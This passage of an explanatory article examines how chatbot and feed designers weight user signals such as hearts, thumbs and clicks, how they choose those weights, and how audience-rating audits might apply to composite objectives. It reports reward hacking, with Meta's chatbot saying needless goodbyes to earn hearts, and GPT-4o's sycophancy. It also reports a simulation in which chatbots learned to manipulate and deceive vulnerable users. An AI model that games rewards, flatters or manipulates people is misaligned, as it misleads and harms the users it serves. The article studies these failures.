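The 28% increase is fairly secure, with a 95% confidence interval from about 19% to 37%. The interval for the 9.7% increase runs from under 1% to almost 19%. Both intervals are probably too narrow because they treat every prompt as independent. Meta assigned people to the three versions, and one person can send many prompts, so a few users who often send hearts could affect the result more than the calculation allows. The 9.7% increase might not be distinguishable from zero if the calculation took this into account.

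The answers became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, but hardly changed in length. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The heart model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, so it could reward a pleasant manner but was little help with accuracy. It also tended to give justified refusals lower scores. Filtering out the training examples responsible barely helped, so the team relied on the safety reward to counteract this.

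The strangest effect of training was that the chatbot said goodbye more often in chats that weren't ending. People tend to send a heart as they say goodbye, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The heart model could learn that goodbyes and hearts go together, but not that both usually follow a chat that went well.

When one user typed gibberish several times, the version with the highest weight on hearts said goodbye each time. Han and colleagues found obvious reward hacking only in this version, but the version with the lower weight had the same problem in a less conspicuous form. Its answers contained "bye" almost three times as often as the original's, and in one example it replied to a greeting by telling the user it had been nice chatting. Both versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the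 original.

The goodbyes can explain only a small part of the 28% increase in hearts. If a goodbye doubles the chance of a heart, raising the share of answers that include a goodbye by 2.1 percentage points would increase hearts by only about 2%. Most of the increase must have come from something else, probably the warmer tone. "Bye" was easy to notice because anyone can search for a word, but removing it would leave most of the change in the chatbot's behaviour.

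The helpfulness reward could do little to prevent any of this, because Meta used separate prompts for each reward. An answer to a heart prompt could gain points for a needless goodbye without losing any for being unhelpful. Han and colleagues suggest counting hearts only when an answer also scores high on helpfulness.

### Did Meta maintain helpfulness?

Han and colleagues' own figures contradict the claim in their introduction that training raised hearts by up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety". The helpfulness score of the version that received 28% more hearts fell by 16%. With the lower weight on hearts, the score fell by only about 4%, but the gain in hearts was much less certain.

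The percentages themselves are hard to interpret, because the helpfulness scale has no natural zero. Adding 10 to every score would leave all the comparisons between answers unchanged, but the fall of 16% would become a fall of about 2%. The difference between two scores means more. Meta trained its helpfulness model on annotators' choices between pairs of answers, using a standard formula in which a difference of d points corresponds to this chance of choosing the higher-scoring answer:

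probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

If the published averages use the model's original scale, a typical gap of 0.25 points means annotators would choose the original chatbot's answer about 56% of the time, and a gap of 0.07 means about 52%. By this measure, the chatbot with the highest weight on hearts was noticeably less helpful, but most people wouldn't have found it useless. These percentages are a model's predictions, and the published results of the live test cover only hearts.

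The safety results are less clear. Violations rose by 1.4 percentage points with the lower weight on hearts and 1.3 with the higher one, so tripling the weight did not increase them further. Han and colleagues describe the rise as a regression, but readers cannot tell whether it was more than chance without knowing the number of test prompts.

Part of the fall in helpfulness may be due to dilution. When Meta added a weight of 0.3 for hearts to weights that had totalled 1, helpfulness's share of the total fell from 70% to 54%, although its weight stayed at 0.7. OpenAI described a similar weakening of its primary reward. Rewarding hearts may also have directly made the answers less helpful, but the experiment can't separate the two effects. Doing so would require another version in which a harmless third task took up the same share of training.

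Meta had chosen hearts partly because people who sent them were more likely to stay. After adjusting for how much people used the assistant on their first day, a rise of ten percentage points in the share of messages with hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of remaining active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. But ten percentage points is about a hundred times the average rate of hearts, and people who already like the assistant tend both to send hearts and to return. Han and colleagues don't report whether more people returned to the chatbots trained on hearts. They warn that needless goodbyes could damage long-term engagement.

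### Characters designed to keep people talking

A year later, another Meta team was more wary of user reactions. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people can create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team said it aimed to increase engagement, which it measured in two ways. *Breadth* is the average share of periods in a test week in which a user engaged at all. *Depth* is the average amount of engagement among users who engaged. The report doesn't specify which activities count as engagement.

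The main reward came from paid annotators, who compared replies according to how engaging they were. The team also built models to predict five things that users do. They carry on the conversation within ten minutes, send a heart, give a thumbs-up, give a thumbs-down or write a comment about the reply. In a small study, the predictions for carrying on and for thumbs-up mostly agreed with the annotators' reward. But the team found four biases:

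| Bias | What users did | What the reward model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed feedback | Gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question, but rewarded the final answer | To prefer a long answer to a question |
| Endings | Gave a thumbs-up when the chat was ending | To prefer thanks, flattery and farewells |
| Uneven rates | Reacted at different rates to romantic role-play and image requests, for example | To recognise the kind of request instead of a good reply |
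| Earlier turns | Reacted partly to what had happened earlier in the chat | To score the earlier mood instead of the latest reply |

The first two biases reward certain bad replies. A chatbot can get a higher score by guessing what the user wants instead of asking, or by thanking the user when there is nothing to thank them for. The other two make the score less useful for choosing between replies. All the candidate replies to a message share the same request and history, so a reward model that has learned to recognise only those can't identify the best reply.

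Nie and colleagues don't give figures for the biases, but Meta's heart experiment supports the one about endings. Nie and colleagues also compare that bias to ChatGPT's sycophancy. OpenAI didn't mention the ends of conversations in its explanation, so the same bias may or may not have contributed to the sycophancy.

### Version 12

Before each release, Nie and colleagues calculated the new version's *win rate*, which is how often a reward model scored its replies higher than the old version's. A win rate of 50% means no difference, and successful versions usually had win rates of 50% to 65%. For version 12, a reward model trained on users' conversations gave a win rate of 70.7%, but one trained on conversations with Meta's own testers gave 43.7%, meaning it rated version 12 worse than its predecessor.

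The live test supported the second model. Version 12 raised breadth by only 0.05% and lowered depth by 2.9%, whereas version 11 had raised them by 4.47% and 18.2%. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed version 12 towards replies that one reward model overrated. Its heavy use of emoji may have been a symptom, but emoji alone can't explain the failure, because their use had also surged in version 11, one of the most successful releases.

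Version 12 is also an imperfect test of training on user reactions. Annotators had also rated replies from users' conversations, so a reward model trained on those conversations didn't necessarily predict hearts or thumbs. Nie and colleagues don't make clear whether the reward for version 12 included their models of user reactions, but they do cite its failure and the four biases as reasons for not using those models directly in reinforcement learning.

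Direct reinforcement learning runs for thousands of rounds, and if goodbyes are scored too highly, each round can make the chatbot say them more often. Nie and colleagues instead used predictions of whether users would continue the conversation and whether they would give a thumbs-up in *rejection sampling*. A model writes several replies to a real message, the scores help to pick the best one, and if it is good enough, the next version is trained to imitate it. User reactions can influence which ordinary replies the chatbot copies, but are less likely to lead it to produce unusual ones.

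Rejection sampling, or picking the best of several replies, isn't enough by itself to prevent reward hacking. Meta's heart experiment chose the best of four answers at each step, and its chatbot still learned to say goodbye. But that experiment repeated the process for roughly 10,000 steps, whereas CharacterFlywheel built a new set of examples for each version and relied mainly on annotators' preferences. These differences probably protected CharacterFlywheel more than its use of rejection sampling did.

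The team now aims for win rates of about 60% and treats anything above 65% as a warning. The three versions after version 12 stayed within that limit, and engagement rose again. The rule is plausible, but it is based on one conspicuous failure, and the team changed its data and annotation guidelines at the same time.

Chatbots can also pick up bad habits without being rewarded for them. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues hid emoji from the reward model so it couldn't reward them. The chatbot's average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emoji per reply over 120 training steps. They attribute this to the chatbot imitating the style of earlier messages in the conversation. Cleaning up a user signal would not by itself fix a habit like this.

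### More engagement, but was it good for people?

Nie and colleagues avoided training the chatbot directly on user reactions because it could exploit them, not because higher engagement might harm people. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement, with gains in engagement depth of up to 19.4%. The team had safety rules and tests and described well-being as one purpose of the product, but reported no measure of users' well-being.

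Some of its improvements probably served users. In the team's tests, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. Unnecessary refusals of users' requests fell from over 20% to under 5%. People might have talked more because the characters had become less frustrating, or because the characters had become harder to leave. A week of engagement data would look much the same in either case, as with the session lengths in the potato-chip model of Kleinberg and colleagues.

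Averages can also hide what happens to a few people. Before any of these production results appeared, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots on feedback from simulated users in settings such as therapy and booking travel (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). The chatbots learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, a chatbot could learn to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else. Extra safety training and AI judges helped in some settings but backfired in others.

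Those users were programs, so the experiment can't show how often real people would reward manipulation. But its authors could decide who was vulnerable and check how the chatbot treated them, which a company can rarely do with its customers. The four sets of evidence therefore have quite different strengths:

| Evidence | What changed between versions | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Several parts of training at once | How much the thumbs reward contributed |
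| Meta's hearts | Only the weight on hearts | Whether users were better or worse off |
| CharacterFlywheel | Data, rewards, methods and features | How much any one user signal mattered |
| Simulated users | Feedback and the share of vulnerable users | Whether real users would respond similarly |

Meta's heart experiment is best for measuring how the weight on a user reaction affects a chatbot, and the simulations are best for testing whether a chatbot can treat some users differently. Neither can be used to estimate how many real people a flattering chatbot harms. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died. Reporters look for such cases, so the count can't be used to estimate how common they are or how many the chatbot caused.

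That question would be hard to answer with an ordinary A/B test. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of its users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some of them would presumably have had the same symptoms without ChatGPT. At that rate, a test with 10,000 people in each group would include about seven people with such signs per group. If a new version doubled the number to 14, the difference would still be small enough to be due to chance, while a modest rise in thumbs-up among the other 9,986 people could be easy to detect.

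## How should the weights be chosen?

Meta's engineers chose a weight for heart reactions by trying 0, 0.1 and 0.3 and comparing the results. Other methods calculate weights from data, but they all need a target that the weights are supposed to increase. Even the formula in *Choosing the Right Weights* works only if the designer already knows how well each signal tracks value.

### Judgement and A/B tests

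The usual method is to start with plausible weights and adjust them through a series of A/B tests. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (Jeunen, Mandav and colleagues, 2024) describes this process on two short-video apps, each with over 160 million monthly users. A model predicted nine user actions, which were weighted and added into one score. Staff at ShareChat, a social media company, searched for the weights that made this score correlate best with retention, then tuned them by hand over several rounds of tests.

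Developers have to use judgement to choose which weights to test, because there are too many combinations to test them all. Nine signals have eight independent ratios between their weights, so trying every combination of three values for each ratio would take 3⁸, or 6,561, versions. One of the apps needed a test on ten million people to detect a rise of about 0.13% in retention. At five million people per version, testing every version at once would take about 33 billion users.

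Staff at several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that actions requiring time, effort or clear intent tend to be the best predictors of retention. By this rule, a long comment should get more weight than a short one, and a bookmark more than a click. Facebook's 2018 point system followed much the same rule, and it rewarded arguments because angry comments also take effort.

The tests rest on the assumption that an effect measured over a week or two will last. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, asked 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities about this assumption. Most thought that effects rarely change sign over time. In 200 tests at Netflix, for example, the launch decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time.

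Content quality is one of the few areas where the known exceptions cluster. Facebook removed several quality terms, such as its clickbait penalty, from the feeds of a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than other users. A short test would therefore have favoured removing the quality terms, so the reassuring average from Netflix is little help in choosing the weight on clickbait.

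Retention also responds slowly. On social media, the effect of a ranking change on daily users takes about a month to reach half its final size, according to the experts. If the effect follows an exponential curve, 15% of it has appeared after one week and 28% after two. Tests on viewers also don't measure how creators would respond if the weights changed for everyone, as the Polish party did when Facebook changed its weights.

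### Starting from one trusted signal

*From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* describes a way to infer what many signals mean from one signal, called an *anchor*, whose meaning the designer is willing to assume. For Twitter's notifications, Milli, Belli and Hardt used the "See less often" button as the anchor and assumed that nobody presses it on a notification they value.

Let V = 1 mean that the user valued a notification and A = 1 that the user pressed the button. Let b be a pattern of other actions, such as a click followed by a reply. Nobody can observe V, but the log shows how often each pattern comes with a press of the button:

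P(A=1, b) = P(A=1 | b, V=1) × P(b, V=1) + P(A=1 | b, V=0) × P(b, V=0)

The same equation holds with A = 0 in place of A = 1. If the designer knows how often people press the button on notifications they value and on those they don't, only P(b, V=1) and P(b, V=0) are unknown. The two equations are enough to find them, as long as the two pressing rates differ. Dividing P(b, V=1) by the sum of the two then gives the probability that a user who behaved in this way valued the notification.

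Suppose users value half of all notifications and press the button on 5% of all notifications. Since they never press it on the ones they value, they must press it on 10% of the rest. If they press it on only 1% of notifications that lead to a retweet, then they value 90% of those notifications. Assuming a different share than half would rescale the results without changing their order.

Now suppose that users press the button on 12% of the notifications they click. The same calculation gives a value of −20%, which is impossible. On Twitter's data, a model that assumed the actions were independent of each other, given whether the user valued the notification, also produced negative probabilities for eight of thirteen actions.

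The researchers realised that people often click on a notification to see what it is before asking for fewer like it, so the model has to allow for this. If people press the button on 30% of the unwanted notifications they click, instead of 10%, then 12 ÷ 30, or 40%, of clicked notifications were unwanted and 60% were valuable. The table shows how much difference this made on Twitter.

| Action | Probability of value, ignoring this link | With the link |
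|---|---|---|
| Turning notifications off | 0% | 0% |
| Click | 32% | 65% |
| Watching a video | 25% | 77% |
| Reply | 57% | 93% |
| Like | 67% | 95% |
| Retweet | 72% | 96% |
| Lingering over 20 seconds | 30% | 99% |
| Quoting the tweet | 100% | 100% |

The model also learned from combinations of signals. A long spell in the app indicated value with 91% probability if the user had opened the app from a notification on the phone's home screen, but with only 64% probability if the user was already in the app when clicking.

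The method assumes that the anchor carries information about value whatever else the user did, that no other action depends on it, and that a press means the same thing whether or not the user clicked first. The designer must also estimate how often people click on notifications they value. To do this, Milli, Belli and Hardt compared notifications that Twitter sent at random with ones its algorithm chose, and assumed that users valued none of the random ones and half of the others. They call this a rough heuristic, since an algorithm trained to get clicks may get more of them without providing more value.

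The evidence for the model is that its final estimates look sensible. But the researchers changed its structure when earlier estimates didn't, so the results partly reflect what they expected to find. They suggest comparing the estimates with survey answers but don't report having done so. Some of the estimates are also doubtful, because people quote tweets to mock them, and someone who enjoys doing that has no reason to press "See less often".

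The anchor therefore defines what "value" means, and a different anchor would have different problems. Milli, Belli and Hardt considered using likes, but people also like a tweet to bookmark it or to end a conversation, much as users of Meta's assistant send a heart to say goodbye.

### Predicting a long-term outcome

A company that wants people to still be using its product in six months can't wait that long after every test. The economist Susan Athey and co-authors proposed using a *surrogate index* to predict the outcome from early behaviour. The company takes old records of both, such as a person's clicks and comments over one week and whether that person was still active six months later, and fits a model that predicts the second from the first. It then applies the model to the first week of a new experiment and compares the average predictions for the two groups. If the model is a weighted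 sum of the early signals, its coefficients are the weights.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the assumptions behind this. The company must assign users to groups independently of their likely outcomes, which randomisation achieves. The change must affect the outcome only through the early behaviour in the model. Early behaviour must also predict the outcome the same way in the old records and the new experiment.

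If these assumptions fail, the index can rise while the outcome falls, which statisticians call the *surrogate paradox*. Suppose half of an app's users have plenty of free time. They click 20 times a week, and 80% stay for six months. The other half are busy, click 10 times a week, and 40% stay. In this data, retention equals four percentage points per weekly click. The company then tests a feed with more clickbait. Everyone clicks two more times a week, but the clickbait annoys people, and retention falls by three percentage points.

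| Users | Clicks, old feed | Clicks, new feed | Stay, old feed | Index predicts, new feed | Stay, new feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty of free time | 20 | 22 | 80% | 88% | 77% |
| Busy | 10 | 12 | 40% | 48% | 37% |
| Average | 15 | 17 | 60% | 68% | 57% |

The index predicts a gain of eight points, but the new feed causes a loss of three. Most of the error arises because people with more free time are more likely both to click and to stay, which makes clicks look more useful than they are. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that hidden causes like this lead companies to overestimate long-term effects. If the company could compare people with equal amounts of free time, it might find that clicks don't predict whether people stay, and it would then forecast no change. It would still miss the loss of three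 points, because clicks don't measure annoyance.

Microsoft deliberately made Bing's search results worse for some users. According to Sigerson and colleagues, those users put more effort into rewording their searches but gradually came back less often. A company that treated more searching as a good sign would have approved the change.

Even so, surrogate indices have worked quite well for making decisions. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) tested one against revenue over 18 months. After the first month, the index's estimates of the effect were indistinguishable from estimates using the real revenue. Choosing whom to target based on revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably beat the existing policy. Two organisations at the 2026 workshop also found that their indices usually led to the same launch decisions as the long-term outcome.

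The music service Pandora ran a 21-month experiment on how many advertisements to play and compared the results with estimates from ordinary user records. Even with elaborate statistical adjustments, the estimates were often biased, and some had the wrong sign.

Many of the experts preferred to use the short-term version of the outcome itself, which is simpler and which they found hard to beat. To predict daily use in six months, for example, a company would look at daily use this week. This also avoids a practical problem with elaborate indices, because managers stop trusting a number when nobody can explain why it moved. But it doesn't work for outcomes that have no short-term version, such as bookings by people who travel once a year. Netflix's tests give some support to quick decisions in general. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) concludes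 that, under fairly reasonable assumptions, the benefit of running more tests outweighs the extra reliability of waiting.

The best way to avoid the free-time problem is to learn from past experiments instead of user records. The company calculates each experiment's effect on clicks and on retention, then checks whether changes that raised one also raised the other. Each experiment assigned people to groups at random, so every group has about the same share of people with more free time.

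People with free time are never spread perfectly evenly across groups, however, and most experiments have tiny effects. A group that happens to have slightly more of these people will show both more clicks and better retention, which brings back the bias. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (2023) addresses this by splitting the data, so that the company can measure the effect on clicks with some users and the effect on retention with others. The same chance imbalance then doesn't affect both measurements.

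Learning the weights from experiments requires many long, varied experiments, which Sigerson and colleagues say few platforms have. The next change must also resemble those already tested, since a hundred tests of button colours would provide little evidence about clickbait.

### Randomising the weights

The ShareChat team went further and experimented on the weights directly. Jeunen and colleagues gave 4.5 million users randomly varied weights for three weeks, then estimated how well other weights would have done. Users whose random weights were close to a candidate set count for more:

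estimated reward = Σkᵢrᵢ ÷ Σkᵢ

Here rᵢ is the reward from user i, such as whether that person came back. The factor kᵢ is the probability of drawing that user's weights from a narrow range around the candidate, divided by the probability of drawing them in the experiment.

With so many candidates, one may have the highest estimate by chance. The team therefore compared cautious estimates near the bottom of each candidate's margin of error. If one set of weights scores 5 with a margin of 3 and another scores 4.5 with a margin of 0.5, the cautious estimates are 2 and 4, so the team would choose the second set.

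The distribution from which a company draws random weights also matters. Suppose it draws each of eight weights independently and uniformly from a range around its current value. The chance that all eight land in the middle 80% of their ranges is 0.8⁸, or 17%, so most users get a feed with at least one weight near the edge of its range. Jeunen and colleagues recommend drawing from a bell curve instead, which produces more feeds close to the existing one.

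Retention was too noisy to use as the reward. The margin of error for the learned weights included a gain of 300%, which no ranking change could produce. The team instead used a more sensitive measure it had learned from past A/B tests, then compared the resulting weights with the hand-tuned ones. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the change over two weeks.

| Measure | App A, 6.4 million users | App B, 10 million users |
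|---|---|---|
| Used the app the next day | −0.05% to +0.07% | +0.01% to +0.25% |
| Time in the app | −0.07% to +0.34% | +0.08% to +1.14% |
| Number of heavy users | +0.07% to +0.30% | −0.07% to +0.51% |
| Learned reward | +0.04% to +0.27% | +0.03% to +0.51% |

The method raised its own target on both apps, which is good evidence that it finds better weights for a given target than people do by hand. Retention rose detectably only on App B. "Retention" here means using the app the next day, which is a short horizon for a measure meant to represent long-term growth. The tests measured only how much people used the apps, though Jeunen and colleagues call the gains an important improvement to users' experience.

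### When training makes the weights obsolete

A feed can keep using learned weights while its audience stays much the same, but a chatbot changes as it trains, so weights that suited its old answers may not suit its new ones. *From Clicks to Preference* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem with ByteDance's chatbot Cici, which suggests three questions for users to ask next. The team combined a model of users' clicks with rewards for qualities such as variety, brevity and safety.

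The team started with pairs of suggestions, one that a user had clicked and one that the same user had ignored. People tend to click whatever comes first, so the team kept only pairs in which the user had skipped an earlier suggestion and clicked a later one. It then used logistic regression to find weights that gave the clicked suggestion the higher total as often as possible.

During reinforcement learning the total reward rose, but some of the individual rewards fell steadily. Yin and colleagues therefore went back to tuning the weights by hand. They raised the weight of any reward that was falling and lowered the weight of any that dominated, until all the rewards were rising. This is a sensible fix, but it assumes that no reward should fall, however large the gain elsewhere.

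The final version got 34% more clicks per display than a version that relied on instructions alone. Most of that gain came from training the model to imitate good suggestions, which had produced a 25% increase before any reinforcement learning. Clicks were both the target and the measure of success, although reviewers also found the final suggestions more useful.

### Asking people

Surveys can supply a target other than behaviour. YouTube, for example, collects star ratings and uses a model to predict them for viewers who gave none. Other platforms ask a random sample of viewers about one item, such as whether a post was worth their time. Five of the seven platforms at a workshop held by Cunningham and colleagues already used such surveys.

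The predictions are weak. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the model explains about 4% of the variation in answers. The same model can also work better for some subjects, such as cats, than for others, such as politics. Weak predictions can still be useful for choosing among thousands of posts, even though they are unreliable for any single post.

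Platforms also score quality without asking the viewer. They pay people to rate posts, train models to detect tabloid-style content, or check whether a post appeals to people who usually disagree. An internal Facebook study found that comments that engaged a politically diverse audience tended to be much better than comments that appealed to one side.

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that adding surveys and quality scores can increase retention more than using engagement signals alone. The published evidence is stronger for quality scores than for surveys. It includes the experiment without quality terms and a Facebook test that sent people only the notifications most relevant to them. Those people spent less time on the site at first but more after a year. These results give companies a commercial reason to care about quality, but they don't show that retention and quality always rise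 together.

A survey's other weakness is that people choose whether to answer. Suppose a platform asks 1,000 viewers whether a video was worth their time. A hundred are fans of its maker, and 90% of them would say yes, compared with 40% of the rest, so the true figure is 45%. But if 20% of fans answer and only 2% of the others do, about 20 fans and 18 others reply, and the survey result is 66%. The platform can correct for this by giving the others' answers more weight, but only if it knows who the fans are and if, within each group, the people who answer resemble those who don't.

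This is still better than counting likes, because the platform can at least choose whom to ask, and can do so at random. Most likes and comments come from a small minority of users who select themselves.

### Limits and curves instead of fixed rates

A designer who can't defend any fixed exchange rate between hearts and accuracy might find it easier to set a limit. In reinforcement learning, the system can then pursue hearts as long as average accuracy stays above a floor. Engineers usually do this with an adjustable penalty:

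reward = hearts + λ × (accuracy − floor)

Training raises λ, the weight on accuracy, whenever accuracy is below the required minimum and lowers it whenever accuracy is above. If all goes well, λ settles at a value that keeps the model just at the minimum. Training therefore finds the exchange rate between accuracy and the other signals, so the designer doesn't have to choose it.

Suppose a chatbot that earns h hearts per 1,000 answers can reach an accuracy of at most 100 − h²/10 percent. With an accuracy floor of 90%, it can earn 10 hearts, and with a floor of 60%, it can earn 20. Earning one more heart would lower accuracy by about two points at the first floor and about four at the second. Choosing a floor therefore also sets the rate at which accuracy is traded for hearts. A floor is easier to discuss, though, because people can more easily debate whether 90% accuracy is good enough than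 whether a point of accuracy is worth half a heart.

The model gains nothing by exceeding the floor, and it will exploit any fault in how the company measures accuracy. An average can also hide a few terrible answers. A limit on each answer avoids this. NVIDIA, for example, rewarded short answers only if they were also correct. ByteDance used a softer limit for suggestions, with a penalty that began above 12 words and grew with length.

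Another option is to give each reward diminishing returns. The formula that converts a difference in reward into a probability of being preferred, 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᵈ), does this naturally, because it flattens as d grows. The designer compares each answer with an ordinary reference answer and adds the logarithms of the probabilities. Adding logarithms ranks answers in the same order as multiplying the probabilities:

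| Answer | Warmth above reference | Accuracy above reference | Plain sum | Chance of beating reference on warmth × on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gushing | 4 | −2 | 2 | 98% × 12% = 12% |
| Balanced | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 73% × 62% = 46% |

The plain sum gives the gushing answer the higher score, while the product scores the balanced one much higher. Raising warmth from 4 to 10 would add less than two percentage points to the gushing answer's chance on warmth, too little to make up for the errors. A ceiling like this would also have kept Facebook posts from scoring a billion points. But the designer has to choose the reference answer, which determines where the curve begins to flatten. If most answers are already far above it on accuracy, the formula will stop rewarding accuracy.

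### Reading a signal in context

Even a well-chosen weight treats every click the same, though people click for different reasons. For example, when a search engine shows an AI-written summary above its results, someone may open a web page and read it for over 30 seconds because the summary failed to answer their question, or because it answered the question so well that they wanted to learn more.

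*From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to tell such cases apart. The model receives the query, the summary, the user's actions and the text of any page the user opened. It first explains what each action suggests about the summary and labels the action positive, negative or neutral. Then it predicts the user's satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 5.

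The researchers trained the system on 5,271 searches from a commercial search engine and tested it on 1,318 others. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.46 with users' own satisfaction ratings, compared with 0.41 for the best conventional method. A version without the extra training also had a correlation of 0.41, which fell to 0.38 without the text of the pages and to 0.35 without the user's actions. Both the text and the actions therefore improved the predictions, though most of the variation in satisfaction remained unexplained.

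The ratings came from a pop-up questionnaire, so the method learns only from people who chose to answer, and they may differ from other users. It also still relies on a weighted sum. Wang and colleagues trained the model with a reward that combined how accurately it predicted the rating with how well it agreed with another model's labels for the actions. They suggest using the predicted satisfaction to train the system that writes search summaries directly. That would be a harder test of the method, because the system could learn to write summaries that lead to behaviour the model misreads.

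### Learning from comments

Users sometimes explain what they liked or disliked, and reducing their feedback to a score loses most of that information. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two comments that might both become a score of 0.8, one calling an answer redundant but correct and the other calling it compact but full of typos.

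Their method keeps the feedback in words. A model writes an answer, and a reviewer comments on it. Training then puts the comment before the question and teaches the model to produce that answer, so the model learns what kind of answer leads to each kind of comment. To get a good answer, the user puts praise before a new question. In a second stage, the model repeatedly answers questions with praise placed before them, receives new comments, and trains on those.

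On five sets of mathematics problems, this raised a small model's average accuracy from 27.0% to 38.7%, about the same as the 38.4% from GRPO with scores. The comments affected the model. On one set, it scored 68.5% with praise in front of the question and 17.1% with a comment calling the answer incoherent.

GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, wrote all the comments, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with real users. When the model imitated ordinary people, whose comments are vaguer than a professional reviewer's, accuracy in a comparable test fell from 35.3% to 32.8%. Comments like "thanks, perfect!" at the end of a chat might cause the same problem as heart reactions.

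Removing the score also didn't prevent unwanted feedback loops. When the praise included words such as "concise", the model wrote shorter answers, received more praise for brevity, and was then trained on those answers. Answers kept getting shorter until Luo and colleagues filtered out comments about length. They had also used scores to decide which comments counted as praise. Someone still has to choose whether to ask for an answer that is "accurate and clear" or one that is "warm and clear", and that choice replaces the weights.

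### Who chose the target?

Thomas, Kazai and colleagues (2024), drawing on experience with large search engines, write in *What Matters in a Measure?* that choosing a metric "locks in one's definition of a good system". Fitting the weights to data also locks in a definition, but it replaces the separate judgements about each signal with a single judgement about the target, which is easier for people to debate.

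But the usual target, retention, is itself a behavioural signal. People may return to a product because it is useful, because it is hard to resist or because they have no alternative. The flattering version of GPT-4o also did well on return visits. Companies could fit the weights to users' well-being instead, but Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes seldom affect well-being enough for an ordinary experiment to detect. Retention is popular partly because it is easy to record and brings in money.

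At present, the company's own staff almost always choose the target, although users or the public could take part. The choice of method depends more on what data the company has:

| If the designer has | A suitable method | What someone still has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| A few plausible sets of weights and enough users | A/B tests, run for longer when quality is at stake | Which results count as success |
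| One signal with a clear meaning | An anchor model | The anchor, and how actions depend on each other |
| Years of user records but few long experiments | The short-term version of the outcome, or a simple surrogate index | The outcome |
| Many long experiments on similar changes | Proxies learned from those experiments | The outcome, and which experiments are similar |
| Millions of users and freedom to vary their feeds | Randomised weights | The reward |
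| People willing to answer questions | Predicted survey answers | The question, and how to correct for who answers |
| A minimum standard that it can measure reliably | A limit, or a reward that counts only above it | The standard |
| Several rewards, none of which should make up for failure on another | Diminishing returns on each reward | The reference answer |
| Signals whose meaning depends on the situation | A model that reads them in context | The ratings that train it |
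| Detailed written comments | Training on the comments | Which comments to aim for |

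## How can a composite objective be audited?

American broadcasting has long experience of letting outsiders check a number that others depend on, the audience rating. In 1960 Oren Harris, chairman of the House committee responsible for broadcasting, opened an investigation into the accuracy of ratings, according to PPC Land's *Media Rating Council*. The subcommittee that pursued it succeeded the unit that had exposed rigged quiz shows. Broadcasting Telecasting (1963) reported that by early January 1963 three ratings firms had accepted Federal Trade Commission orders about their research, without admitting that they had broken the law.

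Public hearings ran from March 1963 to September 1964. The subcommittee's staff wanted firms to publish each rating as a range instead of a single figure, but Weekly Television Digest (1963) described the broadcasters' Rating Council as basically against this. Nielsen, the largest firm, wanted only an audit, and it largely got what it wanted. The committee's report of January 1966 advised against a law because regulation would burden the government and probably achieve no more than the industry could. By then the industry had set up the body now called the Media Rating Council, which issued its first standards in March 1964.

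### What the council checks

The Media Rating Council's *Minimum Standards For Media Rating Research* (2011) doesn't tell a firm what to count as an audience. It sets rules for how the firm produces its figures and what it must disclose. Several of them would apply to AI training with little change:

| Subject | Rule for a ratings firm | A similar rule for an AI reward |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting | Use a systematic, consistent method, defend it with data, and disclose it with reasons | Disclose each weight and the evidence for it |
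| Changes of method | Warn subscribers in advance and estimate the size of the effect | Announce a new thumbs-up reward before release, with its measured effect |
| Non-response | Report how many households the firm selected and how many gave usable data | Report what share of users ever leave a heart |
| Insiders | Keep broadcasters' employees out of the sample | Leave out employees' own reactions |
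| Errors | Record the size, cause and correction of each, and keep the record for two years | Keep a similar record of faults in the reward |

The staff's idea of ranges partly survived, because every ratings report must include standard errors and a plain explanation of them.

The rule on weighting is hard to transfer from audience ratings to a composite objective. A ratings firm mostly uses weights to correct its sample. If young adults make up 10% of the panel and 20% of the population, the firm counts each of them twice, and an auditor can check the 20% against the census. There is no comparable reference for how many likes a comment is worth. An auditor can still check whether a company applied its weights consistently and whether its evidence supports the stated purpose, but the audit does not cover the choice of purpose.

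George Ivie, the council's chief executive, described the procedure to Congress in *Written Testimony of George W. Ivie* (2009). At least once a year, an accounting firm examines the sample, meters, editing and calculations and writes a report of up to 400 pages. Council members with an interest in that medium question the auditors and vote. Ivie then makes a recommendation, which can differ from the members', and the full board decides.

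The board had about 115 members in 2009, one for each member organisation. These organisations included television networks and advertisers. Ratings firms can't join, although they pay for their own audits. The audit reports are confidential, so outsiders learn whether a service passed but not what the auditors found. Beville, the historian of ratings, was the council's executive director from 1971 to 1981.

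### Nielsen's suspension

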